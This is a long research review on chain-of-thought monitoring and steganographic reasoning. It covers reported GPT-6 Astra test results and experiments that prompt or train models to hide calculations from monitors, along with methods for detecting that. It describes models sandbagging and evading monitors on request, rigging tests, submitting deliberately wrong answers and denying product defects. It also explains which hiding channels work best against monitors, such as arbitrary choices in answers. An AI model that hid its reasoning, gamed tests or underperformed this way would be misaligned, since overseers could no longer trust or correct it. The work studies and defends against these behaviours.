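OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its CoT. The company says it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down the drop in monitorability by test, and the results show mainly omission, with some rationalization.

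Most of the loss came from shorter CoTs that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty CoTs more often than its predecessor. In three of the test environments, the difference between the two models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length. This is hard to reconcile with a code, which would make the longer CoTs unreadable too. It does not prove that brevity caused the loss, because the runs with longer CoTs may differ in other ways.

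Two environments still showed a difference at equal length. One tested whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced a medical answer, and the other concerned destructive actions. In both, OpenAI's additions changed Astra's answers, but Astra's CoT gave a reason that looked independent of them. A monitor cannot recognize this kind of rationalization from a single text. In a third environment, with coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround more mildly than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI attributes most of that difference to the monitor's threshold, and says that the wording is consistent with more motivated reasoning but is not necessarily deliberate.

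The card also reports a test in which OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the CoT caught every successful attack. When the prompt disclosed the monitor but did not ask Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and Astra wrote much less. Some of the successful attacks had no CoT at all, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

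In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, and disclosing the monitor had little effect on how often it caught Astra. The rate fell only when Astra was explicitly told to avoid detection. The monitor then caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's actions are little help in detecting this behavior, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one.

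Astra also has much more control over its CoT than earlier models. In CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed 60.9% of instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The reassurance from March therefore no longer holds for the newest model. RL reduced control in the earlier study, but Astra's control increased during RL.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide computation by asking it to secretly solve a mathematics problem during a programming job and hide the result in its code. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw everything and looked for irrelevant mathematics always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide reasoning that it needs to write down, so evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no CoT. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*,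 a post on LessWrong, calls the claim that Astra is unable to use steganography unjustified. The test supports the narrower claim that Astra failed to hide its reasoning when asked to, against a monitor that knew what to look for. It does not show what Astra could learn if training rewarded it for hiding its reasoning.

The limit OpenAI describes is also changing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as the time a person would need. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. This fits the earlier objection that more capable models lose less by not writing out their reasoning.

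AISI did find that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. A reader can still generally follow the text, and AISI expects that some of the phrases would make sense with more context. The change shows that reasoning can become harder to read without being disguised and without any incentive to hide it.

OpenAI has not established why Astra's reasoning changed. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the CoT, which would make Astra another case of omission without a monitor's penalty. It has found that control over the CoT rose together with the ability to work without a CoT. Some outsiders suspected that the network's architecture was responsible, but OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses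 a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which put each token through the same layers several times and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

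## Tests of whether models can reason steganographically

Astra could not hide its mathematics from OpenAI's monitor. As of September 2026, Schulz and colleagues knew of no production model that had reasoned steganographically. They suggest three explanations. Developers may put too little pressure on the CoT to reward hiding. Models may have too little control over their CoT to hide anything in it. Or hidden reasoning may be hard to learn even when training rewards it. Astra's greater control over its CoT weakens the second explanation.

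The third explanation matters because a safety argument that developers would like to make fails if the model can reason steganographically. The argument is that if a dangerous plan takes a lot of written reasoning, and the CoT contains no such reasoning, then the model is not working on such a plan.

### Separating hiding from reasoning

To study the difficulty of learning in isolation, Schulz and colleagues switched off the CoT and had models hide the work in their answers. Each test combined an ordinary request, a hidden multi-step calculation, and a rule for recording the intermediate results in the ordinary answer. The model gave the calculation's result on a separate last line, which the researchers removed before a monitor read the text.

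The tests compared three tasks. In messaging, the prompt supplied the values to hide. In encoded reasoning, there was no ordinary request to answer. In steganographic reasoning, the model had to calculate the values and hide them.

All three calculations involved keeping track of something. In the simplest, each instruction kept or flipped a state of 0 or 1. In another, the model added numbers and recorded the remainder after dividing the total by 3. The third was a shell game, with a ball under one of five cups. A network can in principle do the first two in parallel, without writing down intermediate results, so a right answer does not prove that it used the hidden text. The shell game is a stricter test, because computer scientists believe a network of fixed size can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves. However, the theory does not give that limit for a real model,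 and the prompted tests used only ten moves.

The researchers therefore also measured how often each model got the answer right without writing any reasoning. If hidden intermediate results do not raise accuracy above this baseline, they probably only record what the model had already worked out internally.

The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly a text seemed to contain material unrelated to the request. Schulz and colleagues counted a text as covert if it scored 3 or less. In a check on full answers, at least 94% of ordinary texts scored that low, while nearly all texts with values openly inserted at the start scored higher. The monitor was not given the hiding rule, which would have let it decode most of the texts directly.

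### Prompting

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight frontier models a description of each rule and two worked examples. Several models could hide a supplied message accurately without arousing suspicion. With one rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash hid 87% of the values correctly at an average rating of 1.2. When reasoning steganographically, almost every model was either accurate or covert, but not both. The models typically recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance.

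On the shell game, no model was more accurate with steganographic reasoning than with no reasoning. GPT-5.5 improved with encoded reasoning after seeing a few examples, but up to five examples did not help it reason steganographically. On the easier keep-or-flip task, it got all 49 covert answers right, compared with 45 out of 50 without reasoning. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but the model could already do the task, and the researchers made many such comparisons.

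*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025), an earlier study, showed that prompted models could pass hidden messages, but it also found little evidence of hidden reasoning. The best evidence was a small gain on a tracking task, where GPT-4.5 answered about 75.5% of the questions correctly when told to hide its working and 72.1% when not asked for any encoding.

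OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two showed a gain. However, the hiding instructions also explained the tracking task more fully than the baseline prompt did. When the researchers added the same explanation to the baseline prompt, the gain disappeared for one hiding method and shrank by about half for the other.

The remaining gain held up in a larger follow-up, at 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points, but the models had not hidden the right values in their text, since decoding it gave results at or below chance. In the model and setting with the largest gain, writing an ordinary answer first did not help. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the instruction led the models to go through the moves one at a time as they wrote, without using the hidden channel. They have not tested this explanation, but the replication shows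 that better accuracy alone does not establish steganographic reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Training is a stronger way to elicit an ability than prompting. Schulz and colleagues used RL on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and gave it the hiding rule in the prompt. For the two steganographic behaviours, the reward was

R = 0.1f + a × (1 − (s − 1)/10)

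where f is 1 if the answer has the right format and 0 otherwise, a is the share of hidden values that are correct, and s is the monitor's rating. A perfectly accurate answer therefore keeps all of the reward for accuracy at a rating of 1 but only a tenth of it at a rating of 10.

On the keep-or-flip task with five steps, the model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps. Steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% encoding accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, after 760 training steps and nearly 49,000 attempts. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would score 70%, and the results for each position look much like that. Messaging faced the same penalty for suspicion, so the penalty does not explain the failure.

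The researchers also let the model design its own hiding rule, in case the original rule was a poor fit. The model reached 98% accuracy in encoded reasoning within 100 steps and 99% in messaging within 140, but its accuracy in steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% from step 100 to step 280.

These results bear on whether a code could develop gradually during training. The reward gave credit for each correct value, so a partly working code scored higher than no code. The model got the easy part of that reward and then stopped improving, even in the first experiment, where it did not have to invent the rule.

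A model may fail under RL because it never happened to produce the right behaviour. Supervised training removes this obstacle by showing the model finished examples. Schulz and colleagues used it to train six models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, on answers in which a program had already hidden the correct values. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy or, for models that never reached it, the number of steps completed and the final accuracy.

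| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not by 19,000 (50%) |
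| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Chance is 33% for the running total and 20% for the shell game. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Models learned steganographic reasoning in six cases, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. In the other five cases, the model did not learn steganographic reasoning within the budget.

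Two of those five failures are weak evidence. Qwen on the shell game and Inkling on the running total trained for only twice as long as they had needed for messaging, while all six successes took more than twice as long as the same model had needed for messaging. Schulz and colleagues take the failure of Inkling, the largest model, as a sign that the difficulty persists at larger scale, but its run was too short to be strong evidence of that.

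The Qwen run that eventually succeeded on the running total also shows that early results can mislead, because the model looked incapable for most of its training. It got no full sequence of nine values right before step 4,300, and fewer than 10% of sequences right until about step 9,500. About 900 steps later, it got more than 90% right. Part of this jump comes from counting a sequence as right only if all nine values are, since a model that gets each value right 80% of the time, independently, gets all nine right only 13% of the time.

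### Why the combination might be hard

Schulz and colleagues hypothesize that steganographic reasoning requires too much computation in a single forward pass. The network has to recover the previous value from text about something else, work out the next value, encode it using the hiding rule, and continue a sensible answer to the ordinary request.

On this view, doing everything at once requires internal mechanisms that none of the easier tasks would create. Supervised training can build them slowly, but prompting and RL do not produce them. The researchers did not design the experiments to test this hypothesis and present it only as a plausible explanation of the pattern.

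The encoded reasoning in these tests was also unusually simple, since the model only had to write one of a few fixed words for the current state. According to Karpov, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that current models could not reason well in more complicated ciphers. The finding that encoded reasoning is easy may therefore apply to short records of a state and not to a full argument in code.

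### The exception: answers full of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning became much easier when the ordinary request was a packing problem. The model had to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit, and the prompt told it to try a series of random packings and report the best one. The task doesn't determine which packings the model tries, so it can use these choices to encode hidden information without making the answer worse.

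With this request, GPT-5.5 succeeded with only the prompt and a few examples. It tracked a keep-or-flip state over 24 steps and recorded the values correctly at every position. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% (roughly chance) when it wrote no reasoning. The eight other models tested all fell to chance before the end, most within the first few steps.

Under RL, the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been stuck at 69% reached 100% encoding accuracy in about 20 steps, on a sequence of nine values instead of five. The contrast is clearest in supervised training, where Qwen needed 10,200 steps to learn the running total when the ordinary request was a short mathematics question. When the request was the packing problem, Qwen had learned it by the first evaluation, at step 100.

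Schulz and colleagues' explanation, which fits their hypothesis, is that the model has nothing else to do for the packing problem at the points where it records a value, so steganographic reasoning becomes nearly the same task as encoded reasoning. Alternatively, the repetitive layout of the answer may make the previous value easier to find. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

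Research on hidden messages also suggests that success depends heavily on having a convenient place to hide information. *StegoBench* tests whether supervised training can teach models 18 known methods of hiding messages in text. The training works mainly for methods that rely on choices of individual tokens, and is far less reliable for methods that require control over a text's structure. Small and medium-sized models often do as well as larger ones. The benchmark does not test hidden calculation.

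In all the RL runs described so far, the researchers rewarded each hidden value, whereas ordinary training would more likely reward only the outcome. Schulz and colleagues repeated the packing experiment, rewarding only the final answer, still subject to the monitor's discount. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 steps. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30, after fewer than 2,000 attempts, and its hidden intermediate values also became accurate, even though the researchers didn't reward them.

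This is the most worrying result in the study, because the large model worked out for itself that a hidden record would help. But the prompt included instructions for hiding one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would have invented a method. Its text was also not covert by the researchers' standard. The monitor's suspicion rating averaged 5.2 over the run and was still around 4 at the end, although it was falling when training stopped. The penalty for suspicion was also milder in the packing experiments. Even at a rating of 10, an answer kept half of its reward for accuracy, so a rating of 5.2 reduced that reward by less than a quarter.

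Schulz and colleagues warn that real agents make many arbitrary choices in their work, such as variable names. The test-editing agent from earlier sections makes many of these choices in every program it writes. That doesn't show that it could use them to plan a cheat, since a plan is more complicated than a running total.

### Checking that the hidden text was used

A model might calculate everything internally and then record the results in its answer without using them. Schulz and colleagues tested for this with error injection. They took a hidden record that a trained model had written, replaced one value with a wrong one, and had the model continue from there. If the model relies on its record, the later values should be wrong in a way that follows from the inserted error. If it recalculates from the prompt, the later values should return to the correct sequence.

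For example, suppose a model records a running total as its remainder after division by 3, the record goes 1, 2, 0, 1, and the researchers change the second value to 0. A model that reads its record will add the next number to the altered total and continue with 1, 2, while one that ignores the record will continue with 0, 1.

The test covered eight trained runs, with an error injected 20 times at each of the nine positions. In the two RL runs on the packing problem, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. In the Qwen model that had learned the running total through supervised training, only 2.5%, 8%, 19% and 45% of the later values followed the error when it was injected at the first, second, third and fourth positions, respectively. When the error was injected at later positions, between 80% and 95% did.

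These numbers suggest that the model can recalculate about three or four steps internally and depends on its record beyond that. The failed prompting and RL runs also got only the first few values right. Two different measurements therefore give roughly the same limit on internal calculation, which is good evidence that the failed models were only writing down what they had already worked out.

The results for the other models are less clear. On the running total, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct values more often than it followed the error (43% against 28%), while Inkling-Small, trained in the same way, did the opposite (24% against 53%). On the shell game, many later values matched neither sequence. An inserted error is unlike anything the models saw in training. The test therefore shows which source a model follows when the record and its internal calculation disagree, but the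 model may use both when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive.

They did not run this check on GPT-5.5, so the evidence for that model is the gap between 92% and 46%. The gap is large, but writing a long answer also gives a model many more forward passes to track the state internally. A comparison with meaningless text of the same length would have helped rule out that explanation.

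### Harder problems and a filler baseline

Karpov made that comparison, with harder problems and without training. The hidden problems were arithmetic expressions, long sums, equations and mazes, and the ordinary requests were conversational questions. For each model, Karpov adjusted the difficulty and kept problems that the model solved with open reasoning but not when it answered immediately, since hidden reasoning would be useful for these.

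A trial counted as a success if all of these conditions held:

- The model's hidden answer was correct.
- The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not detect any hidden or unrelated reasoning.
- The same model failed the problem when it answered directly.
- It also failed the problem when it first wrote 400 meaningless filler characters.

The success rate was at most 0.11 in each of the 18 combinations of model and problem type, and zero in most. Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, and some refused. Others tried to hide their reasoning but got the problem wrong or produced text that decoded to nothing coherent. When a model solved a fair number of the hidden problems, the monitor usually caught it.

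Karpov also compared hidden reasoning with filler on the same problems, counting the cases where only one of them worked. For Claude Opus 4.6, only filler worked in 128 cases, and there were none where only hidden reasoning did. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4-mini, with 14 cases for filler and 11 for hidden reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unequal because hidden reasoning had to get past the monitor to count as working and filler did not, though any monitor would notice 400 characters of filler.

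The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Karpov simplified the hiding instruction and repeated the test on two types of problem, filler beat hidden reasoning by only 5 to 1 for Opus 4.6, and the two tied for GPT-5.4-mini. But hidden reasoning did not outperform filler for any model in either version. None of the ordinary requests offered as many free choices as the packing problem, so these results do not conflict with GPT-5.5's success on that problem.

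Karpov tested messaging separately by having 34 models hide a known sequence of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and on sequences with four digits in total, it encoded 92% of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. With 50 digits, it encoded only 12% of the numbers correctly. Much of the error came from multi-digit numbers, since the model encoded sequences of eight single digits perfectly. The monitor caught only about 1% of its single-digit messages.

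Newer Claude Opus models were better at this, with average accuracy rising from 43% for Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. This trend covers only three models, and other results do not clearly fit it. In a small screening test with a different message, Opus 4.6 scored lower than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Opus 4.7 refused. GPT-4.1 outperformed the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often.

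### What elicitation can establish

These tests measure whether a model can reason steganographically when someone asks or trains it to, not how likely it is to start doing so in ordinary training. Most features of the tests made success easier than it would be for a model acting on its own. The researchers usually supplied a method of hiding, gave examples, chose short calculations and rewarded partial progress. A model that fails under these conditions is unlikely to discover the whole skill by accident in a similar setting.

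A model's failure on these tests is weaker evidence of inability when the model may not have attempted the task. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting tests because the models often refused, and refusals also affected Karpov's results. A refusal reflects how a developer has trained a model to respond to such requests, so it doesn't show what the model could do if training rewarded the behaviour.

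The tests may also have missed easier methods. Neither study searched systematically for the best way to hide a calculation, and the packing problem shows how much the method and the surrounding task can matter. Schulz and colleagues think an equally easy and inconspicuous method is unlikely to exist for ordinary text. This is partly because RL did not find one when the model could design its own, though that search used one fairly small model and ran for 280 steps.

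On the question of which failure training finds first, the results suggest that steganographic reasoning starts out very rare on most tasks. Its frequency varies by task, so no single number describes it. Training can find it in a few dozen steps when an answer contains many arbitrary choices and the model already knows a way to use them. Successful elicitation doesn't show whether the model would reason steganographically if it had an easier way past the monitor. Karpov reports that when Anthropic prompted and trained models against a monitor in *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025), the models mainly produced post-hoc rationalizations.

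The largest gap in the evidence concerns the strongest models. Both studies tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods, and OpenAI's test of Astra also relied on instructions. The models that Schulz and colleagues trained were mostly much smaller, yet on the packing problem the more capable model was the one that succeeded in both the prompting and the outcome-reward experiments. The training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may matter if steganographic reasoning needs new internal mechanisms.

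Schulz and colleagues could not afford larger RL runs on frontier models and would like the safety teams at leading companies to try them. These runs would have to continue long after the model had mastered messaging, because the Qwen model got almost all of its hidden sequences wrong until shortly before it learned to get nearly all of them right.

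## Tests and remedies that distinguish missing reasoning from encoded reasoning

Suppose the test-editing agent rigged a test and the CoT monitor flagged nothing, but the developers discovered the rigging by restoring the original tests. A better monitor would help only if the plan is somewhere in the CoT text. To find out whether it is, the developers can change the text and see what the agent does next.

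### Removing or altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues proposed two tests of how much a model relies on its written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the first, truncation, researchers cut the reasoning off partway and have the model answer immediately. In the second, they insert a mistake into the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted both tests. Corrupting the reasoning changed the model's answer much more often when the model had broken the question into smaller ones than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought. How much a model relies on its written reasoning therefore depends partly on the format it has to use.

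*LIFT* (2025) expresses truncation as a score for each step *i*:

score = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*).

If the model gives its answer with probability 0.90 after the full reasoning and 0.85 after the first two steps, the third step scores 0.06, because the answer was already almost as likely without it. If the probability after two steps were 0.09 instead, the third step would score 2.3.

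Truncating the CoT tests whether the model needs the text, but not whether a monitor can read everything in it. A rationalization of a settled choice should score low on this test from the first step. Encoded reasoning should score high until the hidden calculation is complete, but so should honest, readable reasoning. Omission can produce either result. An agent that needed no CoT will score low, while one that needed pages to understand a bug, and left out only its decision to cheat, may score high.

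Inserting a mistake gives more specific information. If the answer follows the mistake, the model was using the visible content. If the visible argument is only a cover for a code, changing the argument should make no difference as long as the code survives. But developers don't know where the code is, so they may damage it by accident. Schulz and colleagues could inject errors precisely because they had chosen the hiding rule. An altered step can also make the text unnatural or inconsistent, which may change the answer for unrelated reasons, a problem that truncation avoids.

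A gentler form of truncation lets the model continue from each cut instead of forcing an answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used this method, which they took from Du and colleagues. They cut the CoT every eight sentences, sampled 32 or 50 continuations from each cut, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On hard science questions, 42% of a 120-billion-parameter model's CoTs contained such a passage. On moral questions from Scruples, only 15% of a smaller model's CoTs did. In the other CoTs, the model may have settled on its answer before it began to write, or many small steps may each have changed the probability slightly.

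### Paraphrasing as a test

Paraphrasing the chain of thought should reduce the performance of an agent that depends on a code in the wording, but not of one that omitted its plan. A rationalization will also survive paraphrasing, because the excuse is part of the text's meaning.

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the beginning of a chain of thought, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached its original answer. If the reasoning is readable, agreement should rise as more of the text is paraphrased, since the model has less left to redo, but if the text hides a message, agreement should stay flat or fall, because the paraphrase corrupts the earlier work. Agreement rose smoothly on most tasks, though the curve was somewhat flatter on two tasks when the reasoning had six steps.

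Paraphrasing while a model works can also distract it. In one exploratory experiment, asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 7%. In 2025, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* avoided this problem by training new models. Another model paraphrased reasoning written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers trained copies of a base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. The copies trained on paraphrases performed just as well, which is some evidence that Claude was not encoding its reasoning.

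Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, object that this result would also appear if the code had survived the paraphrase. To test this, they trained models to summarize loan applications and to decide on a loan from the summary alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary could convey only in code. Without the code, a reader could decide correctly about 70% of the time. Two of their six codes used formatting, two used word choice, and two used meaning, such as which facts the summary included and how it framed them.

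The models decoded all six codes perfectly before the text was paraphrased. After a paraphrase based on Anthropic's instructions, accuracy was between 84% and 100% for five of the codes and fell to 50% for the sixth. A more aggressive paraphraser reduced accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the formatting and word-choice codes, but accuracy stayed at 95% and 100% for the two codes that used meaning, because a paraphrase that preserves a text's meaning must also preserve a code built from that meaning.

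The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries in a sample, compared with 3% for the milder one. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold error. On summaries that contained no code, it reduced a model's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applications that should be rejected. A drop in performance after paraphrasing may therefore mean only that the paraphraser lost something important.

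This criticism of Anthropic's test has a partial answer. If the paraphraser broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and hidden content, encoding could explain at most about five times the small gap the researchers measured, or roughly 7 percentage points. Having a CoT at all made a difference of more than 50 points. This bound is reasonable for codes in wording, but it does not apply to codes in meaning, which a paraphraser may leave untouched. However, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues planted their codes deliberately, and codes that emerge from reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to break. Mathematics also offers fewer ways to hide information in meaning than a loan summary does.

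Developers can make the test more informative by running the same paraphraser on text with a planted code and on text without one. The first run measures how much of the code the paraphraser removes, and the second measures how much it damages text that has no code.

### Paraphrasing as a remedy

A developer can also paraphrase each passage before the model reads it and continues. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to use encoded reasoning and found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best of these codes to 3 bits per kilobyte. Recording the ball's position in the five-cup shell game takes about 2.3 bits, so a model could record roughly one position in each kilobyte (about 170 words), and could still pass on 300 bits over 100 kilobytes.

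Mathew and colleagues found that paraphrasing did not fully stop hidden messages, which fits the loan results. Even when paraphrasing stops the model from using the code, it does not reveal the plan. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues therefore trained a paraphraser to make coded coin-flip reasoning useful to an outside model, and penalized rewordings that changed the original model's answer. This nearly eliminated the outside model's disadvantage. Giving the outside model more time to think also helped, and it worked out the code words more often.

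None of this restores a step that the agent never wrote. If the CoT contains only an honest-looking diagnosis of the bug, so will the paraphrase.

### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode the text

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues measure which readers a text helps, rather than whether it looks suspicious. They compare a receiver, which may be able to decode hidden information in the text, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that cannot. For a model's own CoT, the receiver is the model itself. The receiver and sentinel each perform a task chosen by the auditor, such as predicting which tests the agent will change, once with the CoT and once without.

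For each reader, the usable information *I* is

I = best expected score with the text − best expected score without it.

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives a normalized gap, which is the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can access. On the coin-flip task, a model trained to use code words gained 52 percentage points in accuracy from its own text. A model that could decode half the code words gained 37 points, for a normalized gap of 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The normalized gap was 0.92 for a model that could decode none of them.

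The gap does not detect pure omission. If the text contains nothing relevant to the auditor's question beyond what both readers already know, neither reader can gain from it, which makes the gap zero and the normalized gap undefined. Open reasoning also gives a gap of zero, because both readers gain equally, so an auditor has to look at the two gains separately. If both are large, the reasoning is readable, and if both are zero, the text does not help either reader answer that question.

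Rationalization should also give a gap of zero, since an excuse is equally readable to both readers, but in practice it might not. The definition assumes that each reader makes the best use of the text, which includes ignoring it if it is misleading, and real models don't always do this. With one of the loan codes, the summaries contained invented concerns that misled the sentinel and reduced its accuracy to about chance. A CoT that describes an honest repair could mislead a sentinel in the same way and produce a positive gap without any code. Before concluding that a model is using a code, an auditor should check that the model itself gains from the text.

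The gap was positive for all six loan codes, including the two that paraphrasing missed, and ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points. One of these gaps was inflated because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style. A gap can also reflect a less capable sentinel, so the researchers suggest comparing several sentinels.

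The gap depends just as much on the auditor's question. When the researchers put a text into a cipher that left numbers readable, the gap was near zero for predicting the answer but large for detecting whether the text mentioned being evaluated. They also prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message gives a gap of zero on all of them. A model acting as the receiver could also deliberately perform badly. The measure is therefore best for checking a specific suspicion, and a gap of zero does not rule out other hidden content.

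### When the text contains no evidence

To calculate the gap, an auditor has to know what actually happened. In the coding experiment from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the starting model had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The monitor flagged 12 of the model's 768 programs, but tests the researchers had held back identified 663 as cheats. A developer with only the monitor would have thought cheating was rare. Zhou and Tao likewise found low monitor scores alongside very different rates of cheating.

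Held-out tests can detect cheating whatever the model writes in its reasoning, but they do not reveal its motives. Anwar and colleagues counted a program as a cheat if it passed the visible tests and failed the full set, but a model that made an honest mistake can also produce such a program. Researchers can instead plant a known influence, as Anthropic did with hints, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. This detects omission directly, but only for influences that researchers think of in advance.

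Comparing the reasoning with the output can expose other failures. In one case that Anwar and colleagues cite, a version of OpenAI's o3 correctly worked out all ten answers to a test in its CoT, then submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong answers. A monitor that read only the calculations would have predicted correct answers.

A model's internal activations may also contain information that its text lacks. On three sets of harmful requests, a simple classifier that read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 69% to 74% in predicting whether the model would respond safely, compared with 60% to 68% for two CoT monitors. The classifier had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on labelled examples, while the monitors had no such training.

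### Training for monitorability

Independent checks can reveal an omission, but they don't make the next CoT more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar and colleagues tried to train models to write more informative CoTs without using monitor verdicts or labels for good or bad behaviour. For the reward, they took their earlier paper's estimate of how much information a CoT carries about the output and divided it by the output's length.

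Suppose there are eight attempts at a problem, and a program has probability 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1 after each of the other seven. The average is 0.1875, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.1875), or about 1.45. If all eight CoTs contain the same generic planning, the program is equally likely after each and the reward is zero, which discourages filler that could precede any program. The training also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of CoTs to concentrate on the worst ones.

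To discourage private codes, the researchers limited changes in the outputs that follow a given CoT. They did not just limit changes in the model's overall behaviour, because a model could cheat at the same overall rate while changing what individual CoTs meant.

The results on held-out problems were as follows, averaged over three runs without the limit and five with it.

| Model | Cheating | Passed all tests | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
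|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After training with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the limit has higher recall, but only 132 of the monitor's 567 flags (23%) across its three runs were for cheats, compared with 369 of 477 (77%) with the limit. The version without the limit also cheated less, partly because its programs more often failed even the visible tests. With the limit, cheats that the monitor missed fell from 85% of all programs to 17%.

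Higher recall does not by itself show that the model now states its reasons. The reward measures how well a CoT predicts the output, and a CoT can do this without its words describing the output accurately. For example, the CoT would predict the output perfectly if honest-sounding text always came before a cheat and text about cheating always came before honest work. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can improve. In revelation, the model still cheats but describes the cheating. In replacement, it moves to a different kind of reasoning that leads to different behaviour.

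To tell these apart, they had the starting model write programs from the newly trained model's CoTs. The starting model passed all the tests 47.6% of the time with those CoTs, compared with 12.0% with its own. The new model passed 48.2% of the time with the same CoTs, so training had mainly changed which CoTs the model wrote, while their effect on the program stayed much the same. This is good evidence that the new text influences the code rather than merely correlating with it. It also means that most of the improvement came from the model replacing cheats with honest work, rather than confessing to the same cheats.

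The evidence for revelation is weaker. The monitor caught more of the remaining cheats, but these may have been a different mix from the original ones. The researchers controlled for this in a second experiment, with a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects. Its CoT often argued that, without a public advisory, the right answer to a customer was no. After training with the limit, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases instead of 55.6%. In scenarios where it was deceptive both before and after training, the monitor's recall rose from 39% to 93%, so the training made the deception itself easier to detect in those scenarios.

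The same training also helped when a model had learned to write less. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for brevity until its median CoT on science questions fell from 881 tokens to 261. Their training then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as graded by a language model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. They have not tested whether any of these gains would last if developers later trained the model against a monitor again.

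The table gives the results that each route predicts when a monitor has missed an action, and the remedies that suit it.

| Route | Cutting the reasoning short | Paraphrasing it | Steganographic gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission where the model needs no CoT | Little effect | Little effect | Zero | Held-out tests; monitoring of actions or activations; training for more informative CoTs |
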